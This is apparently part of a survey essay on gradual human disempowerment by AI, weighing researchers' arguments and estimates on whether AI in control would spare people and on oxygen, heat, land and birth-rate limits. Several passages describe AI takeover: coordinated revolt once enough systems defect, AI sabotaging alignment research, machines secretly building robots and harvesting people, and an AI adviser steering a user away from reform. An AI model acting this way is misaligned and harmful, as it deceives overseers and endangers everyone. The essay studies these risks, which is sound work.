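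Mowshowitz also draws on Kulveit, who argued that people would lose control of the state as their shares of capital and military power fell towards zero. They would then be unable to make the state collect the tax.

The writer Guive Assadi has suggested that property would be safer if AI systems owned some, because they would then have their own reasons to uphold the law. An AI system that seized a village might worry that another would seize its data centre. Mowshowitz replies that the AI systems would come to own almost everything, and could then agree to take what people had left while respecting one another's claims. Rulers have often taken property this way from groups that had wealth but little power. When Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290, he took their houses but not those of his Christian subjects.

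The economists Korinek and Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on this danger, had examined it several years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017). They noted that property owners have not always been the most intelligent people, and that while the gap in intelligence between people and machines was fairly small, people could still threaten to switch off the computers. If the gap grew too wide, they said, people would be like a two-year-old trying to assert property rights against adults.

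Korinek and Stiglitz propose a kind of human "reservation". People already own some of the land and other resources that would become scarce, and rising prices can't hurt them as long as they keep what they own. But they might sell. AI systems might be more patient than people and able to earn more from an acre, so they could offer a price that was hard to refuse. The seller would live well for a while, but her grandchildren would have no land and no way to buy any back. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest limiting people's right to sell to AI systems. Energy gets used up, so people would need a permanent right to a regular supply. Alternatively, they could receive an income that rose with the prices of land and energy, which would solve the problem of the fixed pension.

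A ban on selling protects people from bad bargains but not from theft. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote that their whole proposal assumes superintelligent systems won't use their powers to override people's property rights.

Some owners in history have lost their power and kept an income. In his interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud said that kings began with absolute power and all the property, and ended up as figureheads with a very small part of the surplus. He meant this as a warning, but a figurehead can live very comfortably, as Britain's monarchs have for generations. But the French executed Louis XVI months after abolishing the monarchy, and the Bolsheviks shot Nicholas II the year after he abdicated. Both had enemies who feared that supporters might restore them to power. A powerless humanity might be safer if nobody thought it could regain power.

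Duvenaud also pointed out that living on transfers could turn people against one another. When people earn their own living, one family can succeed without taking from another. If everyone depends on a fixed pot of basic income, a family can get more only if others get less, so people have a reason to argue that their neighbours' way of life deserves less support. He compared the recipients to baby birds cheeping for the same food. The total could still grow if people persuaded the government, or the AI systems, to pay out more, but a divided population would find it harder to defend the payments that kept it alive.

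### Would AI systems in control spare people?

If neither law nor force protects people, their survival depends on the goals of the AI systems in control. The alignment researcher Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI that didn't care about people at all would kill them. Plants, animals and people contain energy that the AI could use. It could get far more from the sun, but it could use both sources, and surrounding the sun with solar collectors would freeze everyone on Earth. It would also have a reason to remove people because they had built one superintelligence and might build another.

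An AI that liked people might keep them alive even if they had no power. Soares compares this to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and which survive largely because some people like them. Soares doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI, and thinks that making it care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

People might also survive for as long as they were useful. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AI systems take over the world after a major war. The survivors live pleasant lives, and many fall in love with AI systems whose job is to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the two ruling systems secretly build enough robots to run an economy without people. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the authority to investigate security matters. The AI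 systems then begin harvesting all living things, including people, as fuel and building material. People in such a world could infer very little from kind treatment about how long it would last.

In reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. Sparing them would set the AI back mainly through delay, because rapid industrial growth could ruin the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on things they barely care about, such as showing respect for gods they don't believe in. So even a very slight preference about whether people survive could be enough to make an AI spare them or kill them.

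He still put the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at around 50 per cent. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AI systems. They would lose almost nothing if they all waited a few days to avoid poisoning a river, but one that waited alone might lose a war. A fairly weak AI might also kill people to carry out a threat, or because it couldn't secure its position otherwise. Some AI systems might have goals incompatible with human life, such as turning the whole Earth into a data centre.

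Soares expected less fighting, because he thought a single AI could win quickly. He also thought that an AI with some fondness for people might replace them with something it liked better. People who care about wild animals might likewise redesign them to suffer less, until little of the original animal was left. Shulman objected to the idea that an AI would need to kill people to stop them from building a rival. He argued that even several superintelligent guards for each person would not use much energy compared with the person's own body.

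In a later exchange, Christiano pointed to humans, the only advanced intelligence anyone has observed. He thought people would give up well over a millionth of their resources to help weaker creatures get what they wanted. AI systems learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for seeming kind, so he saw no reason to expect them to be a million times less kind. Soares doubted that people are kind in this sense. He thought that if they met a young alien civilization, they would rather teach it friendship than grant its wishes. An AI that granted people's wishes might also be dangerous, since only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. Humans are only one example, so they can't show how common kindness is, but they make it hard to be confident that AI systems will have none.

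Christiano's own probabilities show how far apart takeover and mass death can be. In spring 2023 he said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died. As Fortune (2023) reported, he also gave up to a 50–50 chance of "doom" soon after AI reached human level. Some listeners misread these figures, so he published a more careful set:

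| Outcome within about ten years of powerful AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people are still alive | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Christiano gave the chance of takeover as 22 per cent, and the second row subtracts the 11 per cent in which most people die. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete, and by "most" he meant more than half. The other ways of ruining the future include a permanent dystopia and people driving themselves crazy. Most people are therefore alive after ten years in more than half of the bad futures. He warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and they do not cover the centuries that follow.

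Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, gives the most detailed later estimate. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25 per cent. He attributes 15 points of this to industrial expansion. That figure starts from an 85 per cent chance that the AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else, perhaps an alien civilization, would reward them for it. It then allows for cases in which a small motive isn't enough and others in which the motive is large. He adds about 4 points for AI systems that actively want to kill people and about 5 for deaths during the takeover itself.

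Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. One reader accepted his reasoning but put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At that figure, extinction would be the most likely result of a takeover. Survival might also look little like ordinary life. An AI with only a very weak motive to keep people alive could boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or use even fewer resources by scanning their brains and running them as software.

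Greenblatt describes several situations in which a small motive to keep people alive wouldn't be enough. An impatient AI might refuse to wait even a month. Another might mean to save people but never get around to it, as human organisations often fail to do small, cheap things outside their main business. Competing AI systems might be unable to agree to slow their industrial race.

His estimate does not apply directly to the gradual stories, because he leaves out cases in which AI systems gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deal. In the production web, companies gain most of their power through trade. If they kept their promises, they would keep paying dividends, and their owners could buy food. But the industrial race that Greenblatt describes closely resembles the competition in Critch's story. In such a race, an AI system that cared about people might still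 be unable to save them if doing so took a substantial part of its resources. By Christiano's arithmetic, it would take that much only while the machine economy was still fairly small, or during a war in which a few days' delay could mean defeat.

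## What physical or demographic changes could end a powerless humanity?

In Critch's production web scenario, the industrial race ends with farmland, drinking water and oxygen running out. He gives no figures for these, but we can roughly estimate how much a machine economy would have to grow before people could no longer live alongside it.

Local deaths, a collapse in population and extinction differ greatly in scale. A factory that poisons a river kills the people who drink from it. Failed harvests on several continents could kill billions. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) uses a threshold of 10,000 people for extinction. A disaster would have to kill all but one in every 800,000 people to reduce a population of eight billion to that number. A team at RAND, an American research institute, used an even stricter standard when it studied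 how AI could cause extinction. One of its members wrote in Scientific American that the team was interested only in a complete wipeout.

### Oxygen

The atmosphere holds 37,125 petamoles of oxygen, or about 1.2 million billion tonnes, according to Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021) in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*. On their upper estimate of fossil fuel reserves, burning all of them at today's rate would take about 200 years and use 309 petamoles. Combustion therefore uses about 1.5 petamoles, or 50 billion tonnes, a year. At that rate, using up the oxygen would take some 24,000 years. Industry would have to burn fuel about 800 times as fast to use it up in 30 years.

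People would die well before the oxygen ran out. *The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* (Martin, McKenna and Livina, 2016) uses the highest human settlements to estimate the lowest oxygen level people can live with. The highest is Quilcha, an abandoned mining village in Chile at 5,340 metres, where the oxygen pressure is slightly more than half that at sea level. The miners slept there and climbed to work each day. Martin and colleagues found no evidence that people could last more than a generation with half of today's oxygen.

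Halving the oxygen in the atmosphere in 30 years would require burning fuel at 400 times today's rate. At that rate, all the fossil fuel that people might ever extract would last about eleven months, and Keeling and colleagues calculate that burning it would use at most 1.6 per cent of the oxygen. If all vegetation and soils decomposed as well, they would use another 1.2 per cent. Rocks such as shale also contain organic carbon, but very little of it is worth extracting. Machines might deliberately remove the oxygen because it corrodes metal, but Critch describes its loss as a side effect of production.

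Martin and colleagues forecast that atmospheric oxygen could halve in about 3,600 years. They used a curve that Livina and two other researchers had fitted to a few decades of measurements, and they acknowledged that the forecast was disputed. Keeling and colleagues reject it because the curve doesn't account for fuel running out. In their own high-emissions scenario, the loss of oxygen by 2300 has about the same effect on someone at sea level as moving 70 metres uphill. The same scenario warms the Earth by 5.2 °C, so climate change would be a much more serious problem than the loss of oxygen.

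### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, even if none of it comes from fossil fuel. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the effect of added greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre from the sun, roughly 6,000 times today's waste heat. Energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times for waste heat to match the absorbed sunlight.

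Warming becomes deadly before then. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so extra heat of Q watts per square metre warms it by

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1],

where T₀ is today's average of 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. Balbi and Lingam discuss three thresholds, and their formula gives the amount of heat needed to reach each one. At 2 per cent a year, about the average growth in energy use since 1800, each doubling takes 35 years.

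| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat (W/m²) | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Species may die out across the world | 20 | 9 | about 320 |
| 12 °C | Large areas become too hot for people and most other mammals | 42 | 10 | about 350 |
| 42 °C | The Earth may start to lose its oceans | 172 | 12 | about 420 |

These figures probably underestimate the danger, because the formula leaves out any further change in greenhouse gases.

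Critch's forecast requires much faster growth. For waste heat to warm the Earth by 12 °C between 2030 and 2050, energy use would have to double every two years. That is extraordinary by historical standards, but slow compared with the growth of the self-copying factories in one version of his story.

Warming of 12 °C could kill billions of people, but some could survive near the poles, on high ground or in cooled buildings, as long as they had electricity. At 42 °C of warming, the average temperature would be 57 °C, and nobody could live outdoors. An economy that doubled every two years would go from the first level of warming to the second in two doublings, or four years, so people in the last cool places would have very little time to persuade anyone to stop the growth.

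It would be harder to date the point at which humanity's extinction became certain than to date individual deaths from heat, such as those of patients in a hospital that loses power in July. Whether extinction was certain would depend on whether the machines later stopped expanding, moved their industry into space or cooled a shelter for the survivors.

### Land and water

A solar-powered economy would run short of land before it overheated the Earth. Panels warm the planet only by absorbing light that it would otherwise have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, covering all land with perfectly black panels would warm the Earth by about 9 °C, but this would leave no farmland.

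Sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole Earth. Solar panels that turned a fifth of that into electricity could meet all of today's energy demand from about 0.2 per cent of the land. If demand doubled eight times, the panels would cover half the land, and a ninth doubling would take the rest. It would actually take somewhat fewer doublings, because clouds and air block part of the sunlight. But panels could also go on the sea or into orbit, which would leave more land for people.

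Feeding everyone takes little land. If a hectare yields 4 tonnes of grain a year, and a person can live on 270 kilograms a year, which supplies about 2,500 calories a day, then each person needs about a fifteenth of a hectare. Eight billion people would need about 5.4 million square kilometres, or 4 per cent of the world's land. Nobody would thrive on grain alone, and real farms need room for other crops. But Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that farmers feed large quantities of corn and soybeans to animals, and that people could eat these crops in an emergency.

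On the same assumptions, 10,000 people could live on about 7 square kilometres of good farmland. An economy that took 99 per cent of the world's farmland would still leave far more than that. To cause extinction, it would have to take almost all the remaining farmland too, including any that machines had set aside for people.

Water is even harder to use up. If each person drinks three litres a day, humanity drinks about 9 cubic kilometres a year, roughly a tenth of the water in Lake Geneva. Farming needs far more. Industry mostly moves and pollutes water rather than destroying it. A chip factory could use up a valley's river and leave the farmers downstream without water. They would know exactly when the river stopped, and would have to leave or die. The Earth would have to warm by about 42 °C for water to disappear everywhere.

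### When nobody maintains the machines people depend on

People could also starve even if farmland remained. Moersdorf and colleagues modelled how a global loss of electricity, for example from a solar storm or a coordinated cyberattack, would affect harvests. The effect on a farm would be much the same if the factories that made its fertiliser switched to other products.

The model covers corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat. It estimates how yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then simulates their loss. In the first year, farmers ration their remaining stocks, and yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks are gone, yields are 35 to 48 per cent lower than today. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75 per cent. The true losses are probably larger, because the model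 leaves out modern crop varieties.

In the model, at least half of the harvest would remain, but much of it would be far from the people who needed it. Without lorries and refrigeration, grain in Ukraine or Kansas would be of little use to people in Cairo or Los Angeles. Billions might die, many of them within the first year or two.

Extinction would still be unlikely, because many smallholders, and some organic farmers in richer countries, hardly use these inputs. Most African countries lose much less in the model. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how regions would cope with global catastrophes, reports that places that use little fertiliser or pesticide are expected to produce as much food as they do now.

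In a gradual story, those smallholders might no longer exist. If machine-run farms fed everyone for free for three generations, most people would have no reason to learn how to save seed or plough with an ox. Manufacturing skills could disappear too. Large power transformers are often custom-built and already take 12 to 24 months to make, and people who had never worked in a factory could hardly replace one. So more people would die when the machines stopped if everyone had relied on them for longer.

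If a city's pumps and water treatment works fail, people have to drink from rivers and ponds, and disease spreads. People who need insulin die within weeks without it. But humanity lived without modern medicine for almost all its history. Dougan cites Benjamin Franklin's 1755 calculation, in which American women had eight children each and lost four of them young, but the population still doubled every 20 years. A few thousand survivors could therefore recover without hospitals if they had large families.

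Survivors of this kind of collapse could name the month it began, when fertiliser deliveries stopped or the taps ran dry, even if the machines' owners had decided years earlier to stop paying for repairs.

### Extinction through falling births

Humanity could also die out while machines kept everyone fed and healthy. If each woman has one child, and half the children are girls, each generation is about half the size of the last. After g generations, eight billion people have become

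N = 8,000,000,000 × (1/2)^g.

N falls below 10,000 after about 20 generations. At 30 years each, that takes some 600 years.

Women worldwide now have an average of about 2.2 children, and around 2.1 are needed to keep a population steady. Dougan projects what would happen if the average settled permanently below 2.1. In *Human Extinction*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) instead assume that the number of children under five per adult of childbearing age will keep falling by 7.5 per cent every five years, as it did between 2019 and 2024.

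| Projection | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dougan | 1.35 children per woman | Below 10,000 people by about 3000 |
| Dougan | 0.6 children per woman, as in South Korea | Below 10,000 people by 2434 |
| Swanson and Tayman | Births keep falling at the recent rate | Nobody left by 2394 |
| Swanson and Tayman | No births after 2024 | Nobody left by 2134 |

It is extreme to assume that fertility will keep falling as it has recently. After another century of this decline, women worldwide would average about half a child each, fewer than in South Korea today. Swanson and Tayman's earliest extinction date requires births to stop everywhere at once.

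In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) calculate that if women everywhere came to have an average of 1.2 children, as in East Asia today, there would be fewer than a billion people by 2340 and half as many 40 years later. But the decline would end once births returned to replacement level. The population would settle at about 8 billion if that recovery began in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if it began in 2175. They say that these figures are not predictions, and warn that demographers did not design these models for very small populations.

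Spears and colleagues cite an estimate of a 90 per cent chance that the world's birth rate will still be below replacement level in 2300. But extinction would require every group of people to stay below that level. One critic in the discussion *Below-replacement fertility is perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around* argues that groups with higher birth rates would come to dominate. A community of 100,000 people that grew by 1 per cent a year would have about 39 million members after 600 years, by which time everyone else would have almost disappeared.

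This objection is strong as long as people control their own land. A growing community needs more fields and houses, and in a story of gradual loss of control, machines may want the same land. If they confined people to a small reserve, they might also limit how many children people could have. But machines that wanted humanity to continue could make it much easier to raise a family.

### Does AI lower the birth rate?

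None of the main gradual stories relies on falling births, but Dougan connects AI with them. He suggests that in an ordinary population decline, life might get worse as the number of workers fell. People would then have less to give up by having children, and births might recover. Machines would keep life comfortable, so this pressure would never build up. He offers no evidence for this. Unlike Critch, he expects machines to remain tools and to stop working once the last person has died.

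In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, the fertility researcher Daniel Hess expects AI to reduce births by taking young men's jobs and by offering companionship that competes with dating, though he acknowledges that this is speculation. He notes that the Amish have the highest birth rates in the United States, and that the Amish groups who avoid phones completely have the highest of all. If AI companions did reduce births, they would have the least effect on groups like these, which are already growing.

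Demographers are less sure which way the effect will go. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, notes that unemployment and insecure jobs have lowered births, and that AI could bring more of both. But it could also make fertility treatment more successful and give parents more time. In a survey she cites, 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain estimated that within ten years machines could take over 39 per cent of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work. They thought caring for people would be harder to automate than housework. Adserà looks about 20 years ahead and does not discuss extinction.

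The evidence on AI companions is about relationships, not births. Some companion services report tens of millions of active users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier research, that some users have begun to replace intimate relationships with AI. One person quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, still sees friends but no longer feels attracted to people in real life. People who join such a community are not typical, and some might have stayed single anyway.

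OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used chatbots for four weeks. Those who spent more time with the chatbots were more likely to feel socially isolated, according to *Вместо свиданий — экран*, an article in the Russian news outlet Подмосковье сегодня. The study did not establish that the chatbots caused the isolation, and four weeks is too short to show any effect on births.

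The closest evidence about births themselves comes from smartphones. *Could your iPhone be to blame for America's baby decline?* (Boggs, 2026) covers a study which found that smartphones may explain nearly half of the fall in the American birth rate since 2007. The Russian article also describes research on Britain and the United States which found that teenage births fell faster after fast mobile internet arrived, apparently because teenagers met in person less often. AI companions might keep people apart in the same way. But a fall in teenage births over a few years is very weak evidence about what all of humanity will do over centuries.

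If a lack of births ended humanity, nobody could name the day it was killed. Each person would die in the ordinary way, perhaps after a long and pleasant life, but too few children would be born to replace them. Humanity would not yet be extinct even when the last woman was too old to have a child. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such a population might still recover, depending on the technology it had left.

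If births stopped, there would eventually be no young people to look after the old. Had they stopped in 2024, no one under 65 would be left by 2089, and Swanson and Tayman think the remaining people might die soon afterwards without anyone to care for them. With good care, the last of them might live until 2134. Machines that provided this care could therefore delay extinction by about 45 years, but not prevent it.

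## Would a gradual loss of control stay gradual?

Falling births would take centuries to end humanity, and so would waste heat if energy use kept growing at its historical rate. Both estimates assume that nothing more sudden happens in the meantime, which several researchers who take the gradual stories seriously doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI could go wrong "earlier, faster and more dramatically", and treats gradual disempowerment as a danger that remains if humanity survives the sudden ones. In Critch's forecast, too, the slow route begins only if humanity survives the first AGI systems. A slow process might also become a fast one.

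### Recover, or lose nearly everything

In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued in 2019 that a society can't stay half in control for long. If people still have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo most of the damage, such as the manipulation caused by Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they can no longer undo it, nothing stops them from losing the rest of their influence. In the police example, the force improves if the mayor has an AI auditor good enough to find the suppressed complaints, and otherwise it keeps getting worse. Christiano's closing picture, in which human values survive as one weak force among many, lies between these two outcomes, and Shulman doubted that it would last.

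The researcher Tom Davidson reached a similar view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from 2025. He pointed out that people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. These systems would have years to work while institutions slowly drifted. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the work, and people would then face an ordinary AI takeover. Or they might have no motive to help, which Davidson thought people would probably notice.

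Davidson identified ways the middle state could persist. Alignment might get harder as AI systems became cleverer and their work more complicated, so research never caught up. People might also stop wanting the problem fixed, because they had come to prefer AI that flattered them.

Christiano largely agreed with Shulman about the timing. He expected robots to take over soon after the events of Part I, perhaps about a calendar year later. For an AI system thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, that year would amount to a century of thought, so a decline that was long and gradual for the machines could be abrupt for everyone else. On Christiano's timing, a takeover that people may or may not survive follows the gentle decline of Part I almost at once, even though Part I on its own looks like a story about surviving without power.

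Shulman allowed one exception. If several centres of power were closely matched, AI systems might take over some of them before the others solved alignment. He imagined the United States and China being taken over by their own AI systems while people in Japan kept control of their AI assistants and robot army, with both kinds of state lasting from then on. Only part of humanity would then be powerless, and none of the main gradual stories ends that way.

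### How a slow change can end suddenly

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explained why many AI systems might turn on people at the same time. A system that misbehaves alone will fail, because other systems will stop it or alert a human, so rebelling makes sense for each system only if enough others rebel too. He compared this to a coup, in which officers stay loyal as long as they expect their colleagues to.

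A simple model, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter applied to riots in 1978, shows how abrupt the change can be. If the first of ten AI systems will rebel alone, the second will rebel once it sees one other do so, the third once it sees two, and so on, then all ten rebel. If the second system is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first rebels. Before the revolt, both groups would have behaved perfectly for years and looked almost identical to an inspector.

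Christiano expects the calm to become less stable as people hand over more. When AI systems run the data centres, the police and most of the monitoring, fewer of them have to defect before the rest conclude that people are losing. A war could also trigger defections, because it hides strange behaviour and makes it harder for people to step in. A gradual handover can therefore make a sudden loss of control possible, even if nothing alarming happens along the way. Kulveit and colleagues made a related point in replies to readers of their paper. One of them said that a good part of his interest in gradual disempowerment came from believing that it makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between AI developers does.

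Small failures might warn people, but only if people learn the right lesson from them. An audience member asked Christiano whether AI systems might first seize somewhere like North Korea, and he replied that a local failure would be excellent evidence. But engineers might then train other systems not to do what the failed ones did, and those systems might learn only that small attempts get punished.

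This argument requires many systems to share the same fault, which is plausible if companies train them in similar ways but far from certain. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put the probability of outcomes like these at "tens of percent". He also thought experiments would probably show the problem clearly in advance if it was real.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 attempt to classify AI dangers, includes a sudden ending in its definition of gradual loss of control. A series of lesser disruptions weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's blackout fits this definition well, but the paper's own example has no critical event. In that example, AI takes people's jobs, and they end up unable to afford what they need to survive.

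### Would governments step in?

In the 2021 debate over Critch's production web, Shulman argued that governments would not stand by while an economy killed everyone. He put annual output at more than $20 trillion for the United States and more than $14 trillion for China, in a world economy of about $130 trillion. Such countries regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers did not lie about the approaching extermination, presidents and generals would learn that they were going to die with everyone else. There are few enough of these leaders to strike a bargain, and their countries are rich enough to accept slower growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

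Shulman compared this to the way nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another. He thought it a better comparison than climate change, where the people who pay to prevent the damage mostly wouldn't suffer it themselves. He acknowledged that if AI allowed a tiny company or country to match a superpower's weapons, a bargain among the largest states would no longer be enough.

Critch answered that there may never be a moment that calls for a bargain, because each change, like those in his story of the two cultures, is too small to make leaders negotiate. Suppose each change takes away 1 per cent of the control people still have, and no government reacts to a single loss of less than 5 per cent. After 69 changes people have half their original control, and after 230 they have a tenth, and no government has reacted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*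 (2026) raises the same worry about armies, where people might not notice a series of subtle losses until they had given up their authority. It suggests tracking human control over time, as economists track inflation, to catch the decline early.

Small steps are more likely to go unchallenged by a government that reacts only to events than by one that asks for forecasts. A defence minister doesn't need to notice the 40th change if she can ask an honest adviser where the first 39 are leading. The disagreement between Shulman and Critch therefore depends largely on whether leaders would have such an adviser and listen to them.

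Kulveit and colleagues doubted both. In one of their replies, an AI politely confirms that the user is on a path to disempowerment and that avoiding it would take a massive reform of government. It then says it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems are watching, and offers mental health advice instead. This adviser is honest, but it serves the government rather than the user.

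Another participant in that discussion pointed out that an AI that follows people's wishes won't necessarily make them wiser. If someone wants to avoid a painful question, an obedient assistant can help her avoid it. It may also not be enough for only some people to become wiser. If half of the relevant leaders let their advisers negotiate an end to a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race goes on.

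These are good reasons to expect governments to respond late, but it is harder to believe that they would still do nothing once people were starving. One reader asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was going hungry while the country built gold statues of AI gods. Davidson had the same difficulty. He tried to write the most convincing version of the gradual story he could, with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of powerful people who fail to cooperate, partly because they aren't going to die. The machines waste the resources of space on things no human values, but the people in charge stay comfortable and have little selfish reason to object.

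He found it harder to believe that everyone could die in such a story, because people would see death coming and try hard to prevent it. He thought it might require many decades in which it became popular to accept machines as humanity's successors, or in which people treated any warning as a personal attack. If he is right, Shulman's argument gives more reason to expect people to survive than to expect them to keep power, because a slow slide into comfortable powerlessness may never provoke the response that a slow slide into famine would.

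Davidson also questioned whether everyone would lose power. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, he saw little reason why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside. He guessed that total disempowerment with aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few human hands. If power became this concentrated, most people would be as powerless as in the gradual stories, but their survival would depend on other people.

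### Faster ways to kill everyone

One reader raised a different objection to Critch's 2024 forecast. The reader thought that any technology advanced enough to run an entire economy without people would also offer much quicker ways of killing them, and that attack would be far easier than defence. Even if human industries were slowly declining, somebody would use one of these quicker ways, on purpose or by accident, long before the farmland ran out, and that would be what killed people.

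Critch agreed about the near term. He thought that if everyone were dead by 2035, the most likely cause would be an early loss of control over AI. His slow route covers extinction between 2035 and 2050, even if it becomes inevitable well before it happens.

This clears up how Critch divides his probabilities, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The dangerous technology would still exist after 2035, and a slower process gives people and machines more time to use it. If the chance of a weapon killing everyone were 5 per cent a year, an invented figure, the chance of surviving 15 years would be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. Good defences could make the yearly risk much lower. But for extinction to happen slowly, something has to prevent the use of these weapons for the whole period while failing to protect the food supply. Critch does count armed conflict among the ways his slow route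 could end, so his 50 per cent may already include some of the sudden deaths the reader had in mind.

Other readers disagreed about whether an early disaster was so likely. One thought people could fairly easily prevent a runaway improvement in AI if they were scared enough of it, and that they probably would be. Another replied that the heads of the major AI companies were excited about such an improvement and were pursuing it as fast as they could.

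### Resistance and reversal

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences also thinks the gradual stories are too smooth, but because the people in them hardly fight back. His August 2026 paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, focuses on the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, which he argues include only feedback that makes things worse. For example, lost jobs weaken the state, and a weaker state protects fewer jobs. He says both accounts leave out feedback that pushes the other way, as when lost jobs produce a protest movement that gets automation restricted.

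He gives several reasons to expect such a push. People act on what they believe is happening, so a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could change politics years before any AI was able to take over. The machine-breaking Luddites and the rural Swing rioters fought new technology in nineteenth-century England. Today's opponents of AI have tried hunger strikes and corrupting training data, and Hollywood's writers went on strike to demand rules on its use. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddite weavers were.

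Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and social security, China's Communist Party keeps tight control of its economy, and the United States has mostly left AI companies alone. These differences challenge the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". If people kept control in just one large region, humanity would have somewhere safe to live. But that region would have to defend itself against faster-growing neighbours, and in Part I the states that slow down fall behind militarily.

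Jedlička calls a break in the smooth path a "social singularity". He means an upheaval caused by people expecting a technological singularity, the threshold after which AI improves beyond human control. The upheaval could happen before that threshold is reached. The prediction that AI will take over might then prove false because it moved people to prevent the takeover. In an earlier talk, *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?*, Jedlička (2025) said that models of AI progress often underestimate the chance that it slows, stalls or reverses.

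The charge of passivity is only partly fair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and wars, though they come after the collapse has begun. In Critch and Russell's 2023 story, which Jedlička does not analyse, the outcome depends on whether people can shut the companies down by force. Resistance also often fails. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites and Swing rioters had little lasting direct effect, so their revolts are better evidence that people will resist than that resistance will succeed.

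His section on psychology also supports both sides. People who feel that a machine is limiting their freedom may rebel, but others will grow attached to it. In one study he cites, young children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and affections depend on the machines, and radicals who have lost their livelihoods to them.

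Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest or even start it. Human revolts depend on thresholds, just as Christiano's machine revolt does, so events could follow the gradual stories for a long time before a revolution broke out, apparently without warning. Jedlička gives no probabilities and doesn't say which conditions would make resistance succeed.

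The history of kings, which Duvenaud uses to illustrate a slow loss of power, supports Jedlička. One critic of the comparison observed that the English crown did not lose its power smoothly. Charles I was beheaded in 1649 after a civil war, and James II was driven out. Later kings had seen what happened to those who resisted, and gave up most of their remaining power without a fight. The decline looks gradual over three centuries, but it would not have seemed gradual to people living through 1649. The critic thought the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by a peaceful surrender in the rest.

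No published reply to Jedlička is easy to find. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which appeared five months earlier, makes the opposite case. It argues that once AI systems allocate resources, institutions will treat human deliberation as a slow and expensive step and remove it. People could then no longer challenge decisions, which would make the loss of power irreversible. This might explain why appeals and public hearings would stop working. It is much less useful for explaining why strikes, sabotage or revolution would fail, because they don't need an institution's permission.

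### Fast progress and slow stories

Some stories of gradual loss of control take only a few years. In Critch's fastest version, about two years pass before people lose control, and Christiano's 2021 story assumes a transition of about three years. Rapid progress in AI doesn't count against either story, but it is a serious problem for any account in which people stay involved for decades while their influence fades.

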